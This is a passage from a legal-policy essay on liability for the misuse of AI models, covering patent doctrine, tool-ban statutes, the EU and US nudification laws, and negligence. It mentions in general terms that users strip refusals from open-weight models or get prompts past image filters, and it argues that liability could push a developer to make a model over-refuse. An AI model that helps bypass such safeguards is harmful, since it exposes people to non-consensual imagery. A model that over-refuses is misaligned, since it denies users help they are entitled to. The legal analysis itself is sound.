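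In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), the Federal Circuit applied the same approach to software. Lucent owned a patent on a method of filling in forms on a computer, and claimed that people infringed it by using the date-picker, the small calendar for choosing a date in Microsoft Outlook. Microsoft answered that the product was Outlook, which has many other uses. The court replied with an imaginary program whose five features each infringe a different patent. If the product is the whole program, the other four features count as lawful uses whenever one patent owner sues. The seller would then escape every contributory claim, although all five features infringe. The court added that there would be "little dispute" that Microsoft contributed to infringement if it had offered the date-picker as a separate download.

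A court still needs a way to recognise a part. In the Federal Circuit's *I4I v. Microsoft* (2009), the evidence was that some versions of Word 2003 included a custom XML editor, a tool for documents whose text carries labels that other programs can read, and some did not. An expert testified that this made the editor a "separate and distinct feature". The court agreed that the jury should judge the editor on its own, even though it was "merely one of thousands of features" in Word and few customers used it (Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein, *XML Feature in Microsoft Word Permanently Enjoined in US Patent Case*). The decision is usually dated 2010 because the opinion was reissued that March with a revised discussion of wilful infringement (Prost, 2010, *i4i Limited Partnership v. Microsoft Corporation*).

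*Fujitsu Limited v. Netgear Inc* (Moore, 2010) concerned a feature that was switched off when customers bought the product. Netgear's wireless devices could split messages into fragments to send them more reliably, and Philips owned a patent on a way of doing this. Netgear pointed out that more than 40% of the available settings produced no fragments. Judge Kimberly Moore held that leaving a feature off is not a lawful use of it. But Philips also had to prove that customers had switched the feature on, and it had good evidence, from customer-service records, for only four models.

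A court that followed these decisions would work roughly as follows:

1. It would ask whether the feature is separate and distinct. Good evidence would be that the feature has its own hardware or code, or that the maker sells versions without it.
2. If so, it would count only the lawful uses of that feature and ignore the rest of the product.
3. It would decide whether those uses are substantial, considering how common and practical they are, what the feature is for and who buys it. The Federal Circuit let the jury disregard three lawful uses of the XML editor because they gave up the benefit that buyers wanted from it.
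4. It would require proof that somebody actually used the feature unlawfully and that the seller knew the feature was made for that use.

If this test applied to NVIDIA, the lack of any customer who used the download to fetch The Pile might help the company a great deal, but the fact that the download was optional would not.

Courts should apply the test carefully outside patent law. Carrying out a patented method without permission is unlawful whatever the reason, so a part that can only carry out that method has no lawful use. Many other kinds of misuse involve acts that are lawful in some circumstances. Breaking into a network is a crime without the owner's consent, but some owners pay testers to do it, so a part that can only break into networks has a lawful use even when a court examines it alone.

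### An adapter in its own file, and the same adapter merged

An adapter that a modifier uploads as its own file is the easy case, because it closely resembles the separate date-picker download that the court imagined in Lucent. The adapter does nothing without a base model, but the date-picker would do nothing without Outlook, and the court did not see that as a problem. The modifier supplied only the adapter, so the lawful uses of someone else's base model are not evidence of why the modifier supplied it.

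Judging the adapter alone is not enough to decide whether its maker is liable. The security firm's adapter still has lawful uses, unlike one trained to fake nudes of a private woman without her consent.

Now suppose the modifier merges the adapter into the base model before publishing it, by adding the correction BA to the original weights W and saving the sum. If a weight in the base model is 0.50 and the correction to it is 0.03, the merged file holds 0.53. The merged model gives essentially the same answers as the base model with the adapter attached, but it is a complete general-purpose model in a single full-sized file, with no separate adapter.

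On Gajarsa's view, the merger could change the result because the modifier now distributes a whole model with many lawful uses. The majority's view in Ricoh implies that the part should still count, even though the modifier has embedded it in a larger product. The modifier could reply that the merged model is more like a Betamax than a disc drive. The Federal Circuit distinguished the Betamax case because the same tuner and recording features served both lawful and unlawful copying. Likewise, the weight that is now 0.53 may help the merged model write a cover letter as well as produce a fake nude.

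The majority's approach seems better, at least when the base model is public. Anyone who has the original weights can subtract them from the merged ones to recover the correction. The with-and-without evidence from i4i is also available, because the base model is in effect the version without the added part, although a different company published it. Merging is a single round of addition that changes neither what the model can do nor how dangerous it is, so it would be odd if it could change who is liable.

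*Hodosh v. Block Drug* (1987) gives the modifier's opponents only limited help. A toothpaste seller argued that the active ingredient, potassium nitrate, was an ordinary chemical with many lawful uses, but the court judged the toothpaste as a whole. By the same reasoning, a modifier cannot defend a merged model by citing the lawful uses of its ingredient, the base model. However, toothpaste has far fewer uses than potassium nitrate, whereas a merged model usually keeps most of the base model's capabilities, so a court that judged the merged model as sold would still find a general-purpose product.

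Subtracting a model's old weights from its new ones also has limits, because the difference can combine several capabilities. If a modifier retrains all of the weights on a mixture of medical notes, programming exercises and attack code, the difference reflects all three and can't accurately be called a hacking feature.

### An ability that nobody built separately

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gained its hacking ability from broad training. The ability is not stored in a separate file, no engineer designed a component for it, and Moonshot does not sell separate versions of the model with and without it. Under the Federal Circuit's test, the product is therefore the whole model.

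However, a developer can sometimes make a version without a dangerous ability by filtering the training data. This worked far better for O'Brien and colleagues in biology than for Moonshot in hacking, so filtering seems able to keep out knowledge of biological threats but mostly not hacking skill.

An unfiltered model differs from Quanta's drives, even if filtering would have worked. Quanta allegedly designed the infringing components and put them in its drives, whereas a developer that trains on a broad sample of the internet has only failed to filter some data out. Under Cox, that failure would not be enough for contributory liability.

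Chemistry shows why it is difficult to divide a model by subject. A model that teaches chemistry well can explain why some reactions release heat and how to remove impurities from a product. Students and drug chemists need this knowledge, and so does somebody trying to make a poison gas. Details about a particular nerve agent are useful to far fewer people, though these include doctors who treat its victims. A court could perhaps treat those details as a separate unit, but not the general chemistry and reasoning that make them usable, because lawful teaching depends on that knowledge too. The model uses the same knowledge for lawful and unlawful purposes, much as the Betamax used the same tuner for both.

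A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also separate the two by filtering requests instead of dividing the model's knowledge. It can block requests about nerve agents and still answer questions about heat and purification. The filter works imperfectly, since a chemist with bad intentions can ask innocent-sounding questions. It also shows only that the company could have refused a request, which is relevant to whether it took enough care, not to whether it sold a product made for wrongdoing.

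### Should courts judge each capability?

The best reason to judge capabilities individually follows from why sellers are protected. Grokster treats lawful uses as important because they provide an innocent explanation for a sale. Speech recognition explains why NVIDIA would distribute a toolkit, but not why it would include a script for fetching pirated books. If a supplier could remove one capability without affecting the others, the lawful uses of the others don't explain why the supplier included it.

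Judging only whole products would also reward bundling a harmful feature with many lawful ones. A hobbyist who released an adapter for faking nudes would be liable, while a company that built the same function into a popular photo editor would not. With physical goods and ordinary software, bundling takes some work because the seller has to build the other features. Someone who modifies an open-weight model gets those features already built by the original developer.

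Defenders of the whole-product approach can answer that inducement already covers a seller who bundles in bad faith. The majority in Ricoh considered inducement a poor substitute because it requires evidence of intent beyond the sale itself, and a careful seller may leave none. Tigar's ruling partly addresses this problem by treating the distribution of single-purpose code as a possible act of inducement, but other courts may not follow him.

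The main objection to judging capabilities is that a lawyer can make any tool look unlawful by defining the capability narrowly enough. The studios in the Betamax case could have called the product "the ability to keep a library of films whose owners object". Described that way, it has no lawful use. NVIDIA's warning about compilers is an example of the same objection, since every compiler can compile malware.

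Patent decisions partly answer the question of what to judge. In these cases, courts divide a product where its maker did, by looking for separate code, hardware or versions, and they describe each part by what it does. By this test, a video recorder has a tuner and a recording mechanism but no component for infringing copyright, and a compiler has no component for producing malware.

This answer is least useful for the abilities that worry people most, because a general-purpose model has very few parts that anyone designed separately. A high score on a hacking test measures what the model can do, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate hacking component. If a court treated every ability with a test score as a separate product, a developer's liability would depend on which tests researchers had happened to write, and developers would have a reason not to write any.

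The knowledge requirement is a more complete answer to Gajarsa's worry about resellers. Section 271(c) requires the seller to know that the part is specially made for infringement, and Moore held that the seller must know that the resulting use is both patented and infringing. A shop that sells a computer without knowing what is inside the disc drive would therefore not be liable.

Courts can often limit the remedy so that condemning one part of a product doesn't punish the whole. In Lucent, the Federal Circuit upheld liability but set aside the jury's award of about $358 million, partly because, according to Mondaq (2009), the date-picker was a small part of a large program and most of the profit came from the rest. In i4i, the court order targeted the XML editor, so Microsoft could go on selling Word without it.

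Neither solution transfers easily to AI misuse. Patent damages can be based on the value of a feature, but a clinic whose records are stolen loses the same amount whether hacking was 1% of the model's value or all of it. A court can easily order a modifier to stop distributing an adapter, but a developer ordered to remove hacking from a general-purpose model might be unable to comply without damaging the model's ability to program.

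Courts should therefore judge a part alone when somebody made or distributed it as a part, even if a modifier later merges the files. Capabilities that emerged from general training are better judged with the rest of the model. A developer may still have been careless to release a model with such a capability, and a court hearing a negligence claim can examine that decision without treating the capability as a separate product. Legislators who want strict liability for particular dangerous capabilities, however, would have to define each one in advance.

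## Laws against tools made for wrongdoing

Legislatures sometimes ban a kind of tool instead of leaving courts to work out what each supplier intended. Supplying the tool is then unlawful in itself, so the authorities can act before anyone has used it to cause harm. Legislators have to define the banned tool in advance without also covering similar tools that should stay lawful. Under premise 3 of the proposal, a narrow fine-tune's purpose makes its supplier more blameworthy, and most older laws of this kind depend on a tool's purpose or main use. Some of the newest laws on AI images also depend on the supplier's precautions, and they apply to general-purpose models too.

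### Lock-breakers, bugs and hacking tools

Four laws from before the age of generative AI use noticeably different tests.

| Law | Tools it covers | Wording of the test | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 U.S.C. 1201 (US, 1998) | Tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works | "primarily designed or produced" to break the lock; or "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that; or marketed for it | Design, other uses or marketing |
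| 18 U.S.C. 2512 (US, 1968) | Bugging devices | The design makes the device "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications | What the design is good for, and whether the supplier had reason to know it |
| Cybercrime Convention, Article 6 (2001) | Hacking tools | "designed or adapted primarily" for committing a computer crime | Design, together with criminal intent |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A (UK, added in 2006) | Any article, including programs and data | The supplier intends a computer crime, or believes the article is "likely to be used" for one | The supplier's state of mind |

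Section 1201 protects digital locks such as the encryption on a DVD. A tool that meets any one of its three tests is illegal to sell. Congress also extended the ban to any "component, or part thereof", which avoids the dispute that divided the judges in Ricoh. In 2004 a federal court in California stopped 321 Studios from selling software that copied DVDs. The company argued that buyers could use it to back up discs they owned, but the court ruled against it because part of the program did nothing except defeat the encryption.

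Security testers sometimes have to break a digital lock to examine the software behind it. Section 1201 therefore lets people make and share tools for the sole purpose of testing security with the system owner's permission. The security firm from the clinic example could rely on this exemption if its model broke such locks, though the word "sole" makes the exemption unreliable for a tool with several uses.

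Section 2512 covers devices whose design makes them mainly useful for secret interception, whatever the maker intended. A 1968 Senate report gave the example of a transmitter disguised as a martini olive, and explained that having some innocent uses would not exempt a device. The disguise matters because it mainly helps someone hide a microphone. Network administrators openly use programs that capture traffic on their own networks, so such a program would pass the test even though a criminal could use it to eavesdrop. A program that hides on someone else's phone and forwards the calls would probably fail. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, one such app, pleaded guilty and was fined $500,000. Section 2512 also prohibits advertising an ordinary device for secret interception. This resembles inducement, but it applies even if nobody has used the device to eavesdrop.

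The Cybercrime Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, requires its members to criminalise supplying hacking tools. According to its official commentary, the drafters considered covering only tools designed exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could hardly ever prove that. They also decided against covering every tool a criminal might use, because only the supplier's intent would then separate a crime from ordinary trade. They compromised on tools "designed or adapted primarily" for crime, which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Article 6 also explicitly exempts tools supplied for authorised testing. The security firm's adapter is therefore lawful under this article, although it was made only for breaking into networks.

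The British offence has no design test. A supplier could commit it with a text editor, if the supplier believed that a customer was likely to use it to write a virus and attack a computer. For a security tool on open sale, the result depends on whether crime has to be likely with a particular copy or with at least one of all the copies supplied. If 1,000 people download the firm's model and each has a 1% chance of committing a crime with it, any particular copy is very unlikely to be used in a crime. But the chance that at least one copy will be is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 99.99%. If the second figure counted, almost any maker of a popular security tool who had considered these odds would commit a crime by supplying it.

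Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales discourages that reading. The factors it lists include whether the tool is sold through legitimate channels and how widely people use it for lawful purposes. These factors protect established tools better than new ones. For example, a university laboratory that had published a model for attacking hospital equipment only a week earlier would have few users to cite.

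Britain's Fraud Act 2006 contains a similar offence, and police suspected the two men arrested over EvilTokens of committing it. The offence covers anyone who makes or supplies an article, including a program or data, knowing that it is "designed or adapted" for use in fraud. EvilTokens relied on general-purpose models, but its sellers' own additions, such as the ready-made prompts, could still count as articles. A prosecutor would not have to show that anything was wrong with the models.

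### Why Grok made a purpose test look too narrow

The British government applied the purpose test to AI models in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It defines a generator as anything "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them, including information in electronic form. An adapter trained on abuse images easily fits this definition, but a general-purpose image model does not, even if an offender can get abuse images out of it, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

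A few months after ministers settled on this wording, a general-purpose product caused the kind of scandal that the wording would not cover. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions, writes code and edits pictures, and users of the social network X can call on it in public posts. Around the end of 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

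The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear, so a ban on nude images would not have covered all of them. X first limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January 2026 that it had stopped Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

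xAI could fairly have argued that Grok was not made for undressing people and that its customers used it for countless other things. A law against apps designed for "nudification", as people call this kind of editing, would have closed down small websites and left Grok alone. European law had the opposite gap. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covered Grok because it was part of such a platform, but did not cover separate nudification apps. The European Parliament made a new ban a condition of agreeing to wider changes to the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

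### The European ban

The ban is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports that members approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Article 5(1)(ba) of the Act prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) prohibits AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

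A supplier can break the ban in two ways. One depends on purpose: the supplier puts a system on the market that it intends for making the prohibited material. The other depends on safeguards, and applies only if all of the following are true:

1. The system's design, training, abilities or features make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. A user can get that outcome without "significant technical modification".
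3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The Next Web reported that the political agreement would ban tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people in images. The adopted text is much broader, because a company that doesn't intend to produce such images still breaks the law if its image generator readily makes them and the company has done too little to prevent it.

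The general-purpose developer does not have to prevent every bad image. Under the regulation's recitals, which explain the rules, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. If someone found a phrase that got a nude picture of a politician past a well-protected generator's filter, that one picture would not put the provider in breach. But if the phrase became widely known and still worked months later, the provider would struggle to show that it had corrected reported misuse.

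The recitals are also meant to keep lawful uses out of the ban. They exclude cartoonish pictures, and permit medical imaging and clothing try-on apps under conditions. A service may make realistic nude images of real people who consent, but a provider that intends this use needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. Consent is irrelevant for child abuse material, and the exceptions there are for activities that national law permits, which can include testing a system for compliance. British ministers faced the same difficulty over testing, and in November 2025 proposed letting approved AI companies and child-protection groups test models for the ability to produce such material without committing an offence.

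The rule on use in the EU's ban on AI nudification apps applies to "deployers", and the AI Act's definition of that word leaves out purely personal, non-professional activity. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) is therefore too broad in describing the ban as also covering anyone who uses an app to make such images. A schoolboy who undresses a classmate's photograph would fall under national criminal law instead. A business that uses a system for this purpose breaks the ban, even if it had to bypass good safeguards first.

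#### Open-source developers

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not systems that fall under Article 5, so an open-source image generator has to comply with that article. Under the Act, however, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface, so a developer that publishes only the weights could argue that it has supplied a model and not a system. The recitals refer to "open-source releases" of AI systems when they discuss corrective measures, which shows that legislators had such developers in mind but doesn't settle whether bare weights count as a system.

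The maker of an adapter for faking nudes has a similar argument, because an adapter is only part of a model. American law on digital locks covers parts explicitly, and the British bill covers electronic information. The European ban does neither. Its purpose route would clearly apply to somebody who combined the adapter with a base model and offered the result through a website. ("When a modifier becomes responsible for the model" covers the AI Act's rules on who counts as a model's provider.)

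The phrase "significant technical modification" may matter even more to open-weight developers. The safeguards route does not apply to a developer if a user must do substantial technical work to get a nude picture of a real person, but the regulation doesn't define how much work is significant. Removing a large model's refusals takes some skill, but downloading a copy that somebody else has altered takes almost none. The developer is probably safe if the test is how hard it was for the first person to remove the refusals, but could fall within the ban because a stranger altered the model after release if the test is how easy it is for everyone afterwards.

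The better reading is that the developer is responsible for the system it released, and a third party who alters that system is responsible for the altered version. The recitals support this to some extent. Under them, a system should resist foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and later corrections should be judged in light of how the developer released the system.

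#### Hosts, fines and guidance

The ban covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Under the AI Act, "placing on the market" means the first supply in the EU, so a host that offers copies of somebody else's system may fall outside the ban. The Commission is also putting pressure on intermediaries through the Digital Services Act. Stanciuc reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission used that law to require Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they have done about it.

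A supplier that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a start-up with a turnover of €1 million could owe no more than €70,000. None of this money goes to the person in the picture, but the regulation doesn't stop victims from seeking remedies under national law.

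The Commission's draft guidelines on the new ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. They will probably have limited legal force. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* describes its guidelines on the earlier prohibitions as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice.

### Minnesota and Utah

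*Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026) summarises Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, for the state's House of Representatives. The law forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting users access, download or use it to nudify a picture. It also forbids advertising such a service. A victim can sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a website used to nudify 100 pictures could in theory owe $50 million.

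This law's main limit is an exemption for tools that require technical or artistic skill from the user. It has no purpose test or safeguards test. The exemption protects ordinary photo editors, which skilled people could always use to make fake nudes by hand. It rests on the idea that requiring skill keeps the number of fakes down, which seems reasonable, since AI causes harm largely by making them easy to produce.

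The exemption works less well for open-weight models. Installing an image model, finding the right adapter and adjusting the settings takes technical skill today, but somebody could later publish an installer that does all of this with one click. The developer might then be exposed to penalties for every download of a release the law once exempted, despite having changed nothing. Hosts have some protection because Minnesota's law leaves in place section 230, the federal statute that limits online services' liability for what other people post.

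xAI sued to block the law on 27 July. Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction in September because, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports, xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The appeals court for the region put the law on hold on 2 October while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

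Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to a pure safeguards test. It applies to services that generate intimate images on computers the operator controls. Such a service may not give a user a fake intimate image of a real person without that person's consent, and the victim can sue for damages, including for emotional distress. The statute doesn't cover developers whose models run only on users' own devices, so it doesn't cover publishing open weights.

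A service escapes liability if it proves it qualifies for a safe harbour. To qualify, it must not present itself as a maker of such images, and it must publish a policy against them, maintain reasonable safeguards, run a system for checking consent and act promptly on complaints. A service that blocks intimate images altogether doesn't need the consent system. Courts must consider, among other things, whether the safeguards match industry standards and the service updates them.

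Utah makes suing harder by requiring the victim's complaint to set out specific facts showing that the service doesn't qualify for the safe harbour. If her second attempt also falls short, she must pay the service's legal fees for getting it dismissed. Outsiders rarely know how a company's filters work, but a victim may allege that the service made the image without asking for her consent, which she does know. She faces a harder problem later, when the company can ask the judge to end the case before trial based on safeguards that only its own engineers have examined.

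### What each test catches

A fine-tune made to fake nude pictures of real people and offered through a website with no checks fails both tests, because its maker's purpose is unlawful and it has no safeguards. A general-purpose generator with no filters passes a purpose test but fails a safeguards test. A model whose refusals someone removed for novelists would also pass a purpose test, but it would fail a safeguards test if it made realistic nudes of real people on request and its supplier had added no other protection.

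A purpose test therefore suits the proposal, but a safeguards test does not. Under the European ban, a supplier must include reasonable safeguards even if its model has many lawful uses, and the model's generality only affects which safeguards are reasonable.

A safeguards test for hacking tools would be harder to write. Whether a nude picture is lawful depends mostly on what it shows and whether the person agreed to it. A company that cannot check consent can block all realistic nudes of real people, as Utah's statute encourages, with little effect on most of its customers. Blocking all code for exploiting software flaws would also shut out security firms and their clients, because a filter cannot detect from the code whether a network's owner has agreed to the attack. This is one reason the Cybercrime Convention has a purpose test with an exception for authorised testing. Legislators who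 copied the image laws for hacking tools would need something similar, such as checks on who the customer is.

### Objections

#### Vagueness

Under the European ban, safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate" and prevent the material "reliably", but no provision sets a maximum failure rate. That is uncomfortable when the fine can reach €35 million. One reply is that courts apply the standard of reasonable care every day without a number, and that the recitals at least name kinds of safeguard and refer to the state of the art. A fixed list of safeguards would also go out of date within months. Still, the uncertainty favors large companies, which can afford lawyers and testing teams, over a volunteer who maintains an image model.

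Purpose tests are vague too, since somebody has to decide what a tool is "primarily" for. When Germany implemented Article 6 of the Cybercrime Convention in 2007, security researchers feared prosecution for possessing their ordinary tools. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints in 2009, but explained that the offence covers only programs made for committing crimes, not those merely suitable for it. Dual-use and general-purpose programs therefore fall outside this offence, however useful criminals find them.

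In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a coalition of civil-society groups argues that EU legislators rushed the new prohibitions through a bill about simplifying the AI Act, although the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. The regulation's recitals mention that procedure but justify the change by an "urgent need". Both sides have a point, since the apps were spreading quickly, but a slower process might have made phrases such as "significant technical modification" clearer.

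#### Free speech

xAI argues that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. Bot Mutiny quotes its claim that the law is an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". The US Justice Department has filed in support, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* identifies the legal weak point: the law restricts access to software instead of punishing the person who makes or shares a harmful picture. Minnesota replies that it tailored the law narrowly to non-consensual sexual images, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026) reports.

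No court has yet decided who is right. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. But Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes Frank as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of hardship and public interest favoured the state.

The overbreadth argument has some force. Davis and Pampuch list an exemption for skill but none for consent, so the law may forbid a service that an adult uses to make nude pictures of herself. They also mention no defence for a company that took careful precautions. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections", but under this law it could face a penalty each time a user got past them, unless a court decided that a company does not "allow" what it tries to prevent. The European ban and Utah's statute both exempt consensual images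 and give credit for safeguards, so a decision against Minnesota on these grounds would not imply that every similar law in the United States is invalid.

#### Open-source development

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, supported the European ban but worried about its effect on open-source developers. In the organisation's policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argue that nobody can guarantee that users will never get round a safeguard. They would hold suppliers liable only for failing to provide adequate safeguards, and would not ban systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass. If a third party removes a model's safeguards, they would hold that party liable instead of the original developer.

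The adopted text follows much of this advice, but it still requires developers to "correct observed or reported misuse". An open-weight developer, unlike a company that runs its model on its own servers, can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version and ask hosts to remove the old one. That should be enough to protect it, because the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Safeguards before release then become more important, because cleaning the training data is one of the few measures on the regulation's list that keep working once the model is on someone else's computer.

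## Reasonable care: does generality lower or raise the duty?

A victim of AI misuse who cannot prove that a supplier wanted the crime can still sue for negligence. The European ban and Utah's statute require safeguards against one kind of image, but negligence law already requires reasonable care against a wide range of foreseeable injuries. Negligence law is a difficult test for premise 2 of the proposal, because a model's many lawful uses don't show that its supplier was careful.

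### Does a copyright rule suit physical harm?

Suppose a man lends his car to a friend who is plainly drunk, and the friend runs over a cyclist. The lender is liable, even though he meant no harm, because a careful person would have refused to lend it. He cannot defend himself by pointing out that cars have substantial lawful uses.

The staple-article rule fits this case badly. The cyclist has no monopoly to extend, and the rule doesn't depend on how serious the misuse could be. It also concerns the seller's intent, while a court hearing a negligence claim examines the seller's precautions.

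*Legal Realism in Action* (Menell and Nimmer, 2007) argues that the rule was a mistake even in copyright. Courts had based secondary copyright liability on tort principles since the nineteenth century. The Betamax majority borrowed from patent law instead, citing a "historic kinship" between patents and copyrights. Menell and Nimmer find that the authorities the majority cited don't support this kinship. They also found that by 2007 only one reported decision had used the rule to protect a technology company, and that Congress had later changed the law behind that decision. Cox has since moved copyright even further from tort law.

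Defenders of the rule can answer that liability may drive useful products off the market whatever the injury. Judges in negligence cases already take this seriously. Besides the rulings that car dealers needn't check driving licences, Ramakrishnan cites an eye-catching roadside display that might distract drivers. A judge can rule that the advertiser owes no duty to the people those drivers hit, so the jury never considers whether the advertiser was careless. Some courts have protected gun makers in the same way.

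But a judge who makes such a ruling has considered the consequences for the community, and can decide differently where the danger is greater or the precaution easier. The staple-article rule, by contrast, would protect every seller whose product has a substantial lawful use. So the worry about useful products also applies to physical harm, but the staple-article rule does not.

### What the victim has to prove

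In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the supplier owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company that releases a powerful model without carefully assessing how people might misuse it or adding reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. He could not have done this without the model, or if the safeguards had been in place. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing law.

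According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse a supplier for a criminal's misuse of its product only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would find it hard to argue that hacking or biological weapons misuse was unforeseeable, since several of them publicly promised in 2023 to test their models for it. But courts apply foreseeability flexibly, and different states may reach different results, as they have with gun makers.

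Following industry custom is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court found a breach after comparing the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, someone who modifies a model could not escape liability just by showing that other modifiers never check their training data.

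Causation can be harder to prove. A fraud victim may never learn that the fraudster used AI, let alone which model. If the model has open weights, its developer may argue that the criminal would have used another model anyway.

Another obstacle is that negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. It imposes a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances, so the clinic from the running example might struggle to recover the cost of its stolen records. A patient injured because the attack switched off a ventilator would not face this obstacle.

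### The case against strict liability for general models

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than strict liability does, and part of the argument concerns misuse.

1. People can misuse a general-purpose model in a vast number of ways, so its developer has more trouble foreseeing them than the developer of a narrow model does.
2. Risks that are hard to foresee are hard to insure.
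3. General-purpose models produce large benefits for which their developers cannot charge.
4. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from misuse, but received only part of the benefit, would withhold capabilities that do more good than harm.
5. Strict liability for all misuse therefore goes too far.

Ramakrishnan's example of the coding tutor, whose pupil learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, illustrates premises 3 and 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tutor has 100,000 pupils, and each pays $10 and later produces $200 of benefit, mostly for future employers and customers. The developer collects $1 million and the public gains $20 million. If a few pupils steal $2 million in total, the tutoring still does far more good than harm, but a developer that had to repay the victims would lose $1 million. Raising the fee might not help, because most of the benefit goes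 to people who don't pay it.

The developer might keep the tutor but stop it from teaching anything about security. Ramakrishnan gives a similar example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever a user overdoses, it has a reason to make the model refuse far more often than is good for users.

Gabriel Weil suggests that the government should reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave the harms to liability. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not affect the decisions that matter, because even a heavily subsidised developer would save money by refusing to write code that one user in 1,000 might misuse. To change that, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take more expertise than it is likely to have.

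Premise 1 is weaker than premise 3. A landlord who leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked can be liable for a burglary without predicting which burglar would come in. Likewise, a developer needs to foresee a type of misuse, not each crime, and developers already test for hacking and biological weapons. A general model can be misused in more ways, and developers will miss some of them, but that doesn't excuse ignoring the ones they have already identified.

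Premise 2 doesn't rule out strict liability either. Kierans and colleagues explain that Congress dealt with an uninsurable risk in 1957 by capping nuclear operators' liability for accidents at the maximum insurance available. The cap made the risk insurable, though it didn't reduce the harm a meltdown could cause.

The argument also doesn't fully support the proposal, because it shows that developers shouldn't pay for every misuse but not that they should take less care than modifiers. Ramakrishnan rejects zero liability for misuse and would allow claims even over information with mostly innocent uses. An example is a claim against a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring, which would have detected a suicidal user's distress before the model supplied dangerous information. Ramakrishnan accepts, though, that judges may need to dismiss many weaker claims early so that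 the cost of lawsuits doesn't discourage useful releases.

### The case for stricter treatment of general models

Weil favours strict liability for advanced AI and, according to Ramakrishnan, notes that courts might apply a stricter standard to general-purpose models than to narrow ones. The argument for strict liability is that negligence law examines too little. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was careful, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident and so would weigh that risk before setting out.

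Weil thinks AI developers are in a similar position. Some dangers come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". If no known precaution would have helped, a victim cannot name one that the developer should have taken.

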